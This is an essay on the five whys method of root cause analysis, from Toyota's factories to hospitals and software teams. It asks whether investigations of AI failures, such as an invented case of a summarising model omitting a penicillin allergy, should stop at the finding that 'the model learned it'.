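# Five whys analyses of AI failures that stop at "the model learned it"

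## How a five whys analysis reaches a model's training

Five whys is a method for investigating failures in which an investigator asks why a problem occurred, then why that answer is true, and so on for about five rounds. The investigator treats the last answer as the root cause and tries to fix it. The method comes from Toyota's car factories, and hospitals and software companies later adopted it. It also works to some extent on failures of artificial intelligence (AI). After two or three rounds, the questions reach the model's training, the answer becomes some version of "the model learned it", and the analysis can easily end there. Whether it should end there depends on what repeatedly asking why can establish about a machine, and on what training does to a model.

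### Ohno's stopped machine

Taiichi Ohno, the engineer most closely associated with the Toyota Production System, gave the standard example in a book on that system, which appeared in English in 1988. The glossary entry in the Lean Enterprise Institute's *5 Whys* reproduces it. In slightly shortened form it runs:

1. Why did the machine stop? An overload blew the fuse.
2. Why was there an overload? The bearing had too little lubrication.
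3. Why too little? The lubrication pump was not pumping enough.
4. Why not? The pump's shaft was worn and rattling.
5. Why was the shaft worn? The pump had no strainer, so metal scrap got in.

Read from last to first, the answers explain how the machine fails: scrap grinds down the shaft, the loose shaft moves less oil, the dry bearing drags, the motor strains against it and the fuse blows. A mechanic who stopped at the first answer would replace the fuse, and the new one would soon blow too. Replacing the shaft would keep the machine running longer, until scrap wore out the new shaft. A strainer keeps the scrap out, which protects the shaft and all the parts that depend on it.

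A mechanic can also check each of these links by inspecting the machine, for example by seeing whether the fuse has blown or feeling whether the shaft rattles. Miller, in *The Toyota Production System by Taiichi Ohno, Chapter 2 Pt.1*, a commentary on the Japanese text, reports that Ohno valued data but put facts found on the shop floor above it, because only those facts lead to remedies that work.

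The number five matters much less. In Lean Blog's *Even Ohno's Classic "5 Whys" Example Deserves Another Why* (2026), the consultant Mark Graban counts seven links in the chain, because Ohno's first answer combines a blown fuse with an overload and his last combines the scrap with the missing strainer. Graban also passes on an explanation from Art Smalley, formerly of Toyota, that Ohno said five because this particular case took five rounds.

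Graban's larger complaint is that the chain ends too soon, because nobody asks why the strainer was missing. Graban continues the chain with a variant of the story in which a robot's pump lacks a filter. A worker had removed the filter to repair another robot because the stockroom had no spares, and it had no spares because its reorder level was too low. The remedy is then a change to inventory policy, even though the trouble showed up in the pump. Investigators therefore choose the stopping point, the link at which they stop asking why. Graban repeats a rule of thumb from Tracey Richardson, who learned problem-solving as a group leader at a Toyota plant in Kentucky. Under this rule, investigators stop when a remedy at the current link would also deal with all the symptoms above it.

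Ohno summarized the connection between the chain of whys and the remedy as "Five whys equal one how", or 5W=1H, where the "how" is the solution. Card (2016), in *The problem with ‘5 whys’*, quotes the passage, in which Ohno says that repeating the question makes clear both the nature of the problem and its solution. In the pump's case, the whys lead to a single instruction to fit a strainer, which anyone on the floor could carry out and anyone could verify afterwards. Card doubts that the "how" half of the formula spread as widely as the "why" half.

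### Hospitals and software teams

Five whys is one method of root cause analysis, a term for any structured investigation of why an adverse event happened. Behrhorst, Gale and Van (2025), in *The Evolution of Root Cause Analysis*, describe it as a search for both the direct causes of an event and the weaknesses in the system that allowed it. After a medication error, for instance, a hospital might find a confusing procedure, or an alert in the electronic record that staff missed. The practice began in engineering and reached health care in the 1990s, according to *Training health care professionals in root cause analysis*, which describes five whys as one of several tools, alongside brainstorming and fault tree analysis.

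In 1997 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, began requiring root cause analysis after serious incidents. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* reports that hospitals used brainstorming and five whys for the simplest analyses, while more sophisticated ones reconstructed a timeline and looked for latent conditions behind the immediate errors. Card notes that the World Health Organization, the English National Health Service and the Joint Commission nonetheless officially backed five whys, but argues that hospitals should stop using it for investigations because it follows a single causal path. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *5 Whys* still offers staff a template, with a warning that a problem may have several root causes.

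The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015) supports root cause analysis but objects to the name, because it implies one root cause and mentions only analysis when the purpose is to prevent the next injury. The foundation therefore added "and Action". It also warned that the exercise may be pointless unless someone carries out the resulting actions, the equivalent of Ohno's "one how", and measures whether they worked.

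Software companies also adopted the method. In *Joel on Software* (2008), Joel Spolsky described borrowing it to deal with downtime, and credited it to Sakichi Toyoda, the inventor whose loom business gave rise to Toyota. Later that year the entrepreneur Eric Ries set out a fuller version in Startup Lessons Learned's *Five Whys* (2008). In his example, a website went down because its servers were running at full capacity. They were at capacity because new code contained an endless loop, which an engineer had written by mistake. The engineer had not written a test that would have caught the mistake, because he or she was new and had not been properly trained to write such tests. Ries also required a repair at every link, in proportion to the damage. In this case, that meant restoring the site, removing the code, explaining the error to the engineer, teaching the engineer to write tests, and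 changing the induction course. A commenter from IMVU, the company where Ries had introduced the method, replied that the team had since dropped the fixed five rounds as too cumbersome. Ries answered that the number was never meant literally.

In *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) names five whys as its method for finding root causes and tells engineers who arrive at "human error" to ask why the error was possible. AWS now also sells an AI assistant that leads engineers through the questions. The assistant's guide, *Using 5 Whys analysis in incident reports*, departs from Ohno by allowing a branch, a second answer to the same "why" that investigators follow up separately. In one of its examples, a control program wrongly cut the number of servers taking in data from 223 to 174 because its code could not read a label whose format had changed in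 an upgrade. Investigators ask why the code could not handle the new label in one branch and why testing missed the problem in the other. They find that the test systems still had the old labels.

In all of these software cases somebody could open the faulty code and point to the line. A language model offers no such line.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each word or word fragment is to come next. It writes by choosing a likely continuation, adding it to the text and calculating again. The calculation uses a set of numbers, often many billions of them, called parameters or weights. These start out more or less random, and training adjusts them automatically.

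The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. The training program shows the model a passage, looks up the probability it gave to the word that came next, and computes an error, usually the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model gave the right word a 10% chance, the error is about 2.3; at 50% it falls to about 0.7. The program then works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this over trillions of words. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, such as a recipe, a legal threat or a hospital letter, but it has no settled habit of being helpful.

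Everything after that is post-training, which shapes how the model behaves as an assistant or as an agent that carries out tasks. Improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from post-training, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article on an international scientific assessment. Post-training has two main forms.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example responses for the model to imitate. For a medical model, these might be patient records, each paired with a doctor's summary. The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining, but the model now learns to predict the doctor's summary. It becomes more likely to write what those summaries regularly include and less likely to write what they regularly omit, whether or not anyone noticed the pattern.

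In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without an example answer to copy, something scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The score, called the reward signal, may come from human raters, a second model that imitates them, or an automatic check such as whether code runs. Often a single number covers the whole output. If a summary gets eight out of ten, the score doesn't show whether that was due to its accuracy, its brevity, or its confident tone, and training reinforces all three.

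During training, developers save copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints. One way to test an explanation that points to training is to continue training from a checkpoint with different data or a different reward.

Training produces a file of numbers, the model's parameters. If the model tends to leave something out, no entry in the file contains a rule for that omission. It results from a great many parameters acting together on a particular text, and the same parameters contribute to many other things the model does. The tendency is also hard to trace back through training. An investigator examining a worn pump can find scratches on the shaft and the scrap still inside, but a parameter is the sum of a vast number of small adjustments, with no mark to show which documents produced them.

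Researchers are trying to understand the inner mechanisms of models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced its research on the subject in late 2025 with the remark that "nobody really knows how they work internally". It has also trained Claude to translate some of its internal numbers into readable text, and it presents such tools as a way to detect unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning. These tools give investigators something to examine, but they don't yet let them inspect a model as directly as they could open a pump and look inside. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) surveys the problems that remained unsolved in the field that year.

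### An invented case: the missing allergy

In this invented example, a hospital uses a language model to draft discharge summaries, which tell a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital and what to watch for. One patient's record lists a penicillin allergy, but the model's summary does not mention it.

Errors of this type do occur. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, 10 physicians gave 147 sets of written comments on AI summaries of patient charts. They generally liked the tool, but the inaccuracies they reported were more often missing or confusing information than invented facts. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of models that write discharge instructions, also singles out omissions as a danger to patients, though it did not measure how often they happen.

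The hospital's team sits down to a five whys analysis:

1. Why did the summary give no warning? It left out the allergy line.
2. Why did it leave out the line? The model ranked it as unimportant.
3. Why did the model rank it that way? It learned to.
4. Why did it learn that? Its training summaries often omitted allergies.

Here the team stops and orders "better data".

The chain resembles Ohno's. It moves from symptom to cause and ends in a remedy, without blaming any individual. But only the first link rests on observation, since anyone can compare the record with the summary. No one has observed the model ranking anything; the team inferred a ranking from the omission it was meant to explain. The third and fourth answers are training links, which explain a model's behaviour by its training data, its reward or the optimisation process. The remedy, "better data", is also much vaguer than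 Ohno's "fit a strainer". An engineer told to provide better data would not know which data to change or when the job was done.

The team has left a good many questions unasked:

- Did the allergy reach the model at all, or did the hospital's software cut it from the text before the model ran?
- Does the model usually omit allergies, or did it do so this once? What happens if it drafts the same summary twenty times?
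- How many of the training summaries omitted an allergy that the patient's record contained? Has anyone counted?
- Did the habit come from those summaries, from pretraining, or from a reward signal that favoured short drafts?
- Would a model trained on the same summaries, with the allergy lines restored, have included the penicillin warning?
- Why did the doctors who wrote the training summaries leave allergies out? Did they record them somewhere else?
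- Who chose those summaries as examples to imitate, and what did that person check?
- If the hospital tested the model by comparing its drafts with doctors' summaries, could the test have caught an omission that both shared?
- Who read the draft before it went out, and what were they supposed to look for?
- Why was it possible to send a discharge summary with no allergy line in it?

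## Why two teams can reach different root causes

The hospital team in the allergy example asked why the model had left out the penicillin warning, and traced the omission to the training summaries. Another team might ask why the faulty draft reached the next doctor, and find that nobody on the ward had the job of comparing drafts with records. Both teams could have their facts right and still recommend different fixes to the hospital.

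Alan Card, a specialist in health care risk management, based much of his case against five whys on the possibility that two teams can reach different root causes. His paper appeared online in the journal BMJ Quality & Safety in September 2016 and in an issue in 2017. Card attributes three premises to the method: that one path of causes is enough, that the path ends in one root cause, and that this most distant cause is the best place to act.

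### One medication error, three chains

In Card's main example, adapted from a 2006 paper by Battles and colleagues, a hospital patient receives medication meant for someone else. Card offers three chains that could explain it.

| Why? | Printer design | Purchasing | Work culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody checked the wristband | The wristband was missing | Patients with similar names shared a room |
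| 2 | The wristband was missing | The unit's wristband printer was broken | Staff could not feasibly swap beds around |
| 3 | The unit's wristband printer was broken | The organisation had bought an unreliable printer | There were too few nurses for an influx of patients |
| 4 | A label had jammed | It had a poor process for choosing "non-clinical" equipment | Norovirus had hit the nurses |
| 5 | The printer had a poor design | Nobody saw such equipment as critical to safety | Staff often skimped on slow infection control measures |
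| 6 | | | The culture was to "just get the job done" |

A hospital that accepted the first chain would look for a better printer. The second would lead it to review how it buys equipment, and the third to address its staff's habits and the pressures on them. All three chains can be true, since a badly designed printer can jam in a hospital that buys carelessly and rushes its nurses. They differ because "why?" had more than one true answer in several rounds, and five whys has no rule for choosing between them.

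Card thinks it unlikely that any two teams would independently reach exactly the same result. He bases this prediction on worked cases, and did not test it by giving the medication error to separate teams and measuring how far they agreed. The three chains show that the method allows different root causes. Measuring how often real investigators diverge requires giving several of them the same case, as other researchers have done.

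"Exactly the same" is also a strict standard. The first two chains both include a missing wristband and a broken printer, so teams that wrote them would at least agree on repairing the printer.

### A skipped link

The second team started from the missing wristband but didn't ask why nobody had checked it, and it also skipped the jammed label. That left it two extra whys, which it used to reach the hospital's purchasing process. The first team was more careful and used its last why while still examining the printer. A fixed number of whys therefore lets teams that take bigger steps trace a failure further back.

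The skipped question had other answers, though. In Card's hospital, the procedure didn't force staff to check a wristband before giving a drug. In another hospital, staff might skip the check because they don't want to wake the patient, because the print is smudged, or because frequent errors have led them to distrust wristbands. A team that begins with the missing wristband will never find any of these causes. Ohno's compressed answers do less harm because they still include both causes.

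Defenders of five whys reply that such chains are badly made. Graban (2009), in *The 5 Whys Only Work When They're Sequential, Not Scattershot*, describes coaching someone who wanted to know why patients waited so long for discharge. She had asked five related questions, including why consulting physicians were slow to respond and why no transporters were available, but none followed from the answer to the one before. Graban contrasts these with a chain from a pharmacy group. Medication arrives late because first intravenous doses take too long to prepare, preparation takes too long because staff waste time in the work area, and they waste time because the layout makes them walk too much.

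One of Graban's readers suggested checking a finished chain by reading it backwards with "therefore" between the links. Card's first chain then runs: the printer had a poor design, therefore a label jammed, therefore the printer broke, therefore the wristband was missing, therefore nobody checked it, therefore the wrong patient got the drug. Most of this holds up, but the last "therefore" is weak because a missing wristband doesn't force anyone to give the drug. The purchasing and culture chains have the same gap just before the error. Investigators can use the test to find where they need another branch, but not to choose between several sound chains.

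### Thirty paths and 75 causes

Card proposes a causal tree instead. Investigators start from the same event, but they write down every answer to each "why" and then ask why again about each one. His tree for the medication error has 30 paths and more than 75 causes and contributing factors. Besides the printer, these include staff shortages on the wards and in IT, the orientation of agency staff, and poor preparation for outbreaks of infectious disease.

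A team using five whys would pick one of these 75 as the root cause. A more thorough team might run two chains, one for the unchecked wristband and one for the failure to confirm the patient's identity verbally, and find two root causes. Two out of 75 is about 2.7%, so Card claims that the method finds, at best, under 3% of the opportunities for improvement.

The figure of under 3% depends on how one counts. It includes only the last link of each chain as a target, but a hospital that acted on all five links of one chain would cover nearly 7% of the causes. It also gives a jammed label the same weight as a hostile workplace, and the total of 75 depends on how finely the person drawing the tree divides the causes. A single chain still doesn't fully explain the accident, but the percentage describes one diagram and doesn't measure how much safety a hospital loses by using five whys.

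Some practitioners already let their chains branch. Graban writes that slow preparation of intravenous doses might have two valid explanations, both worth pursuing, and that the result may look more like a tree than a stick. Miller, in *Review of The Lean Startup by Eric Ries*, expects a complex problem to produce a tree with dozens of nodes. Here the two sides recommend much the same diagram under different names. Card complains that health care has not generally taught the technique this way, and that a hospital using the standard template gets a single column.

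### Where to act

Miller openly holds the belief Card describes, that the deepest cause is the best target. For Miller, the drill down should ideally end in one simple countermeasure that addresses the true root cause and so blocks every "why" nearer the event. On this view, extra repairs along the way only add cost.

Card's counterexample is a forcing function, a design that makes it impossible to continue without completing a required step, such as a microwave oven that won't run with its door open. In the hospital, a bar-code reader could block the release of a dose until a nurse had scanned the patient's wristband. Card argues that if nobody could give medication without that check, the more distant causes would no longer matter for preventing this error. A jammed printer or a norovirus outbreak could still delay patients' drugs, but it would no longer lead to patients getting someone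 else's.

Real bar-code systems fall short of this ideal. Card still expects one to prevent more wrong-patient errors than a better printer would, because errors with many different causes can be caught when someone gives the drug. Miller's reasoning works for Ohno's pump, where the scrap could get in only one way, but even a perfect printer wouldn't prevent errors caused by a smudged wristband or a nurse who didn't look at it.

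Card wants investigators to look for targets anywhere on the tree, not just close to the event. Changing a culture of haste would be very hard, but it would affect almost every safety problem in the organisation. A hospital could immediately start explaining to patients why staff keep asking their names, which would be cheap, though far from foolproof.

The software version of five whys, which calls for a repair at every link, comes closer to this than the factory version. Ries (2008) suggests about five days of repair work after an outage that took a day from each of five people, and a few hours if three customers lost 25 cents each. Miller calls repairing every link a misunderstanding of the method, but Ries's rule is better for the medication error. A team applying it to the first chain would have to do something about the unchecked wristband, and might well arrive at the bar-code reader.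 A team with the purchasing chain would do neither, because it had skipped the wristband link.

### The monument that was not crumbling from pigeon droppings

Teachers of five whys often tell a story about the Washington Monument. The stone is deteriorating because cleaners use harsh chemicals on it. They need the chemicals to remove pigeon droppings, the pigeons come for the spiders, the spiders come for the midges, and the midges come because the monument is the first to be lit at night. The solution in the story is to turn on the lights an hour later.

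Joel Gross used the story in his classes until sceptical students prompted him to look into it. In *5 Whys Folklore*, Gross (2014) reports his correspondence with Don Messersmith, the entomologist who did the original work, which concerned the Lincoln and Jefferson memorials. Cleaning was one of several causes of damage, along with acid rain, seepage and air pollution, and it did harm mainly through the volume of water used. Most of what the cleaners washed off came from midges, which hit the walls in swarms and left dark masses of eggs. The birds that added to the mess were starlings and sparrows.

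The last link held in a six-week trial. The National Park Service delayed the lights until an hour after sunset on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and Messersmith and a team of students counted midges on those nights and on the others. The delay cut the midges by about 85%. It also ruined the view for people who had come to photograph the lit memorial against the sunset, and after many complaints the Park Service restored the old timing.

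The story shows that a chain can be wrong in the middle and still lead to a remedy that has the intended effect. Even a correct causal link doesn't settle what to do, since no number of whys about the stone would have brought up the photographers. The Park Service found a less elegant fix that lasted better when it sharply reduced the water it used for washing. This acted on the damage directly, whatever was attracting the midges. The wires, spikes and netting it put up to keep the animals off did little to reduce the cleaning. The full programme of repairs took more than five years and cost $25 million.

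A tidy account was circulating early on. Geophysical Institute's *Unfortunately Ecological Abe*, an Alaskan science column that draws on a 1992 magazine article, reports a 90% fall in midges, suggests an award for whoever thought of the fix, and doesn't mention complaints. It correctly blames the cleaning water, so the harsh chemicals must have come from other versions. Even the correction has changed in retelling. Card, citing Gross, places the case only at the Lincoln Memorial and says that pigeons were no issue at all, without mentioning the starlings and sparrows.

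### Answers that nobody has checked

People repeated the monument chain for years because every link sounded plausible. Teruyuki Minoura, a Toyota executive who had worked under Ohno, complained of the same habit in people analysing real problems. *Teruyuki Minoura (Toyota Exec) Talks About Problems with 5-Whys* (Paradies, 2007) preserves his remarks from a page that Toyota later took down. When Minoura asked people why something had happened, they would "reel off five causes as quick as a flash by deduction". He would then ask five whys about each of those, which produced so many causes that nobody could tell which ones mattered. In his view, only observation on the spot can answer a "why?". All but the first link of the missing-allergy chain would fail that standard.

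Minoura blamed a lack of practical training rather than the method, and said that people with proper training could find dozens of problems along with their root causes. Ballé (2026) defends five whys on similar grounds in *Just say the word*. An investigator who understands how a process works can ask what was different this time, while one who doesn't will produce answers like "human error" or "lack of training". Ballé's example is a car that struggles to start one morning because the battery is partly worn, the cold is severe and the oil has thickened overnight. The car could cope with any one of these, but not all three.

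This is a good defence of skilled investigators, but it weakens the common argument that anyone can learn five whys in a few minutes. Card points out that people working on safety and quality in health care often lack formal training in engineering or human factors. Hospitals adopted the questions without the apprenticeship that Minoura and Ballé say makes them work. They may not have adopted the steps that come before the questions either. In Lean Blog's *Why Five Whys Aren’t Always Enough in Lean*, Graban has a team replace the vague worry that nobody scans patients' paperwork with a measured statement that staff scan only 35% of the records patients bring to outpatient surgery. Two teams that skip this step may start their whys from different problems.

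### From root causes to systems in the NHS

*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) lists eight problems with root cause analysis in health care, most of which would remain if investigators used a technique other than five whys. Timelines and five whys do encourage investigators to tell a simple story in sequence, according to the paper. But it also describes local teams without specialist training, working to deadlines of 60 days in the UK and 45 in the United States. Such teams may stop at a "cause of mutual convenience", which leaves out whatever the organisation feels unable to change. Suppliers of drugs and equipment are often outside a hospital's control, so even a correct finding about a badly designed printer may not lead to any change. Estimates of the share of recommended actions that hospitals carry out range from 45% to 70%.

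Their main case is a cataract operation in which a surgeon implanted the wrong lens. The investigators found that there had been two lenses in the room, one brought by an assistant and one by the surgeon, and that the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol stressing the surgeon's responsibility for choosing the lens, and added training, better documentation and a poster about double checks. All four remedies relied on people taking more care. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital chose the wrong lens and implanted it in a different patient. Peerally and colleagues do not say that the hospital used five whys, and the case is at least as much evidence against weak remedies as against linear analysis. They still regard root cause analysis as promising, if trained investigators carry it out and hospitals compare findings across many incidents.

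The National Health Service (NHS) in England has since narrowed the role of five whys. NHS Improvement's *Root cause analysis* (2018) told staff that they could use it "either in isolation or to complement a root cause analysis". *Using five whys to review a simple problem*, later guidance from NHS England and NHS Improvement, says that five whys offers only "a very superficial review of a simple problem" and is unsuitable as a key technique for investigating patient safety incidents in complex systems.

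The NHS guidance gives the example of a patient who arrives late in the operating theatre. The patient had to wait for a replacement trolley because the safety rail on the first one had broken. The rail had worn out without anyone noticing because the hospital had no maintenance schedule. Even this small problem has more than one possible root cause. A team could instead ask why finding another trolley took so long, and conclude that the hospital needed more spares. Paradies, who sells a competing method, asks how anyone can know that a problem is simple before solving it. The guidance partly answers this by suggesting that teams first group possible causes into branches on a fishbone diagram, then use five whys to explore each branch.

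According to NHS Futures, the NHS introduced a new framework for responding to incidents in August 2022 and made it mandatory in its standard contract from April 2024. The framework moves away from root cause analysis altogether, on the grounds that it often oversimplified events and missed interacting factors. Surgeons' News (2024) welcomed the end of "simplistic linear concepts", among which it listed fishbone diagrams, the tool Card had recommended as a replacement for five whys. HSSIB, England's health services safety investigator, reports that organisations face challenges in applying the newer system-based tools and thematic analysis, which looks for patterns across incidents. These difficulties are a reason to favour simple methods, but ease of use is not evidence that a method's answers are right.

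### Asking "how" instead

In Kitchen Soap's *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)*, software engineer John Allspaw argues against asking "why?" because it leads too easily to asking "who?". His example is a chain from a book on web operations. A server failed because an engineer used an obscure subsystem in the wrong way. The engineer didn't know how to use it properly because of too little training, and the chain ends with a manager who had not been thorough enough about training new engineers.

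Allspaw criticizes each answer in this chain. Investigators call the usage "wrong" only because they know that the server failed; at the time, the engineer would have said that it was right. Adding that the engineer did not know the proper way repeats the point. Neither answer describes what the engineer did. Allspaw would ask how the engineer approached the code, which tests and reviews gave grounds for confidence, what similar code had done before, and how much time pressure there was. The answers might show how to make it hard to deploy such code by accident, which the recommendation to "train the engineer" does not.

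In the allergy case, his approach would mean asking the doctors how they decided what to include in a summary, because asking "why did you leave out allergies?" invites an excuse.

Supporters of five whys have responded to the worry about blame. On Lean Blog, Graban reports that the management writer Jeff Liker sees the method as a way of coaching people past their first impression, which is often to blame someone. In Startup Lessons Learned (2009), Ries has teams ask at each level why the problem happened and why their process did not prevent it. If someone made a mistake, they also ask why their tools made that mistake so easy. These questions are close to Allspaw's, and whether a question starts with "why" or "how" matters less than whether the investigators want an account of the work or a culprit. Allspaw's other objection, that investigators construct causes when they choose where to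 start and stop, is harder to answer because asking "how" leaves them with the same choices.

The most detailed practical defence of five whys comes from a facilitator at the software company HubSpot who admires Allspaw. After more than 50 five whys meetings, the facilitator reported that nearly every one reached a point where the chain could go two ways. Often a developer had made a mistake, automated tests had missed it, and weak monitoring had then let it spread. The facilitator asked which improvement would prevent the broadest class of future problems, instead of letting people argue over which cause was the real one. That question offers a way out of Minoura's confusion of causes, and two teams that ask it might agree on a remedy even if they would have drawn different chains.

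The meetings were also easy enough to hold often, and they became more valuable as their number grew. After a bad run of bugs at HubSpot, staff reviewed their old analyses and told the company's leaders that 80–90% of the worst problems would have happened even with the obvious remedy of releasing software less often and having a person check every release. The leaders set up a team to improve the developers' tools. This is one company's account of its own success, with no comparison to another method, but the review resembles what Peerally and colleagues want hospitals to do, which is to learn from many incidents together.

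About half a dozen of the meetings ended at the same root problem, an old and unreliable system that ran on an operating system the company was abandoning. The participants agreed on the problem but could not decide whether to hire people who understood the system, train their own staff or pay for an extremely expensive move, and the system went on causing trouble.

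## Where investigators stop, and how they fill gaps

The HubSpot teams stopped at the old system because everyone recognised it as the trouble, even though they had not agreed on a cure. In a 1990 paper on causality in accident analysis, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained more generally why a search for causes ends. An investigator works backwards from the accident until information runs out, an abnormal but familiar event looks like a reasonable explanation, or a cure is available. Rasmussen called these stop rules pragmatic and subjective because they depend on the purpose of the analysis. Someone who wants to assign blame will stop at a different cause from someone who wants to prevent the next accident.

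### Rasmussen's reasons, applied to a trained model

"The model learned it" can meet all three conditions at once.

Causes are very hard to trace past that point, because a model's parameters don't show which documents shaped them. Rasmussen noticed that it is similarly hard to carry the search "through" a human being, which helps explain why so many accident investigations end at something an operator did. But there are ways around this. In the allergy example, investigators can still question the doctors who wrote the training summaries and the staff who selected them.

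The explanation is also familiar, since people who work with language models know that they learn patterns from examples. But Rasmussen meant a familiar *abnormal* event, such as a valve left open, and learning from examples is what a model normally does. The same explanation would apply if the model included the allergy line in the next patient's summary.

Under the Toyota rule of thumb, the remedy for a cause must also deal with every symptom above it in the chain. The allergy team never showed that "better data" would do this. A cause in training can seem to come with a remedy because a developer can nearly always add training examples.

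Some methods have written stop rules. PRISMA, a form of root cause analysis used in several Dutch hospital studies, has analysts draw a tree of causes under each incident. *Delayed Recognition of Deterioration of Patients in General Wards* (2016) applied it to unplanned admissions to intensive care. The analysts stopped asking why when they had no more objective information, which in that study came from patients' records, or when the underlying cause lay outside the hospital. The first rule guards against guessing. The second is practical, since a hospital can't reorganise its suppliers, but a hospital that had bought its summarising model would have to stop when the causes led to the vendor, even if the vendor could have explained more.

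Unwritten rules seem to be common as well. For *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel interviewed 22 accident investigators from different fields in Sweden. Many of their investigations stopped at "preventable causes", the level at which somebody could find a remedy that was practical at the time. The available remedies therefore helped to decide how many whys the investigators asked, whereas in Ohno's formula asking the whys leads to the remedy. The interviews also suggest that better reasoning alone would not fix this, because most of the influences the investigators described resembled the organisational pressures behind accidents more than flaws in thinking.

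### What you look for is what you find

An investigator's idea of how accidents happen also affects where the search goes. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), Lundberg and colleagues compared eight accident investigation manuals. All eight relied on what the paper calls complex linear models, in which several lines of cause and effect lead to the accident, and the manuals generally directed investigators to people, technology, organisation and information. The causes investigators found reflected those assumptions, and each cause then typically became a specific problem to fix. In *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations* (2011), Cedergren and Petersen argue that because the choice of stop rule is arbitrary, assumptions about accidents largely determine which causes a report emphasises.

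If that is right, separate teams with the same assumptions could agree and still miss the same things. Three Swedish investigations of the same death offer a partial test. In October 2010 a patient was recovering from heart valve surgery in a thoracic intensive care unit. The unit was running short of beds, so doctors moved the patient overnight to the cardiology intensive care unit, where a nurse on a routine check found the patient lifeless. The hospital investigated for 4 months and wrote 14 pages. The National Board of Health and Welfare took 24 months and wrote 18. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority, which normally deals with matters like air and rail accidents, took 33 months and wrote 81.

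Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2017), in *One event, three investigations*, coded every cause in the three reports by its distance from the death in time and in the organisation. The hospital and the accident authority each named four causes. All eight fell within the roughly six hours between the transfer and the death, and none lay outside the hospital. Both reports began with a failed handover between staff, followed by the lack of clear arrangements for patients whom one unit looks after for another. Both also cited how staff used and understood the heart monitors.

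The accident authority's longer investigation also found that someone had actively silenced four red alarms from the control centre, that staff had filed 17 incident reports about cardiac monitoring in the same unit between 2006 and 2012, and that the monitor's Swedish manual was 366 pages long. It still recorded that the equipment had worked as intended, and focused on procedures and staff management. None of the three bodies asked why there was a shortage of intensive care beds, or why a patient had to change monitors when moving between two units of the same hospital.

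Wrigstad and colleagues had expected that bodies with different duties might construct different causes, but the three reports matched. The agreement is less striking than it seems, because the National Board's job was to review the hospital's investigation, and it adopted the hospital's account of the causes. A nearby cause can also be a good one to act on, as Card's bar-code reader shows. The problem is that the investigators settled on nearby causes without looking for more distant ones.

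The same could easily happen with AI. If a form for reporting failures has boxes for "data", "model" and "deployment", two teams may both tick "data" even though neither has counted any training summaries.

### How often trained analysts agree

Card predicted that no two teams would reach exactly the same result. The Dutch hospital studies give some idea of how much the results would differ, at least with a more structured method than five whys. In *Analysis of unintended events in hospitals*, Smits, Janssen and colleagues (2009) drew 300 reports from a database of 2,028 events in 30 hospital units. Experienced analysts had already analysed them with PRISMA. The researchers had 150 of the reports analysed again, then compared the descriptions and number of root causes from the two rounds. The descriptions agreed fully in 54% of cases, partly in 17% and not at all in 29%.

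For the number of root causes, Smits and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two analysts agree on 90% of cases and would have agreed on 60% by chance, kappa is 0.3 divided by 0.4, or 0.75. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa was 0.46 for the number of root causes, which the paper calls moderate. The other 150 reports were used to test whether analysts put a given root cause in the same category, and kappa ranged from 0.71 for the broadest categories to 0.63 for the narrowest.

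Smits and colleagues conclude that the method is reliable, and Card's prediction does look too pessimistic if roughly similar answers count as agreement. But the participants were trained and worked from the same written report, and nearly three in ten descriptions still had nothing in common. Teams that start from the event and have to decide whom to interview could diverge more.

Agreement also depends on how specific the answer has to be. *Feasibility and reliability of PRISMA-Medical for specialty-based incident analysis* (Snijders, van der Schaaf and colleagues, 2009) reports on a year in which safety committees in eight neonatal intensive care units and one surgical unit for children analysed 981 incidents. They found 2,313 root causes, an average of 2.4 per incident, which is a problem for any method designed to find only one. On test cases, kappa was 0.70–0.81 when the committees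 classified causes only as technical, organisational or human. It fell to 0.53–0.59 when they had to separate types of human error, such as slips in routine actions and gaps in knowledge, and to 0.40–0.47 when they had to distinguish between different errors in applying rules.

"The model learned it" is about as broad a cause as "human". Investigators would probably agree on it readily, then differ when asked which examples, stage of training or reward caused the behavior.

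### From facts to conclusions

Participants in an agreement study work from a finished report, so the study can't show how investigators gather evidence. Woodcock, Drury and colleagues (2005) describe a way to observe this in *Using simulated investigations for accident investigation studies*. The researcher gives an investigator a brief description of an accident, and the investigator has to ask for each further fact.

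In *A New Model of How People Investigate Incidents*, Drury, Woodcock and colleagues (2001) ran six such cases, based on real maintenance incidents, with 37 aviation maintenance staff who had investigated before. The participants first set the limits of the event in time and place, then worked through it roughly in sequence until they met some stopping rule and started writing. They considered more facts as the investigation went on, then left some out of their reports. A reader of the report therefore can't tell whether the investigator never found a missing cause or found it and left it out.

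Woodcock and Tsao (2005) describe a larger exercise in *Comparison of simulated accident investigations performed by groups comprised of homogenous “type”*. After a training seminar on human error, they divided 300 safety representatives from one organisation into groups by personality type and gave them a hypothetical accident from their own industry. Most groups retrieved about half of the facts, whether or not those facts related to the cause. They cited few of them in their conclusions, which consisted mainly of inferences about "root causes".

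Investigators' biases can determine which inference fills the gap. In *Measuring base-rate bias error in workplace safety investigators*, MacLean and Dror (2023) pooled results on the tendency to blame a person more readily than the situation. Professional investigators showed this tendency more strongly than students did, yet were confident that they were objective. Safety representatives, by contrast, avoided attributing error to the injured worker, even though the worker made some blameless mistakes in the story. A seminar may have influenced them, or they may have felt loyal to a colleague.

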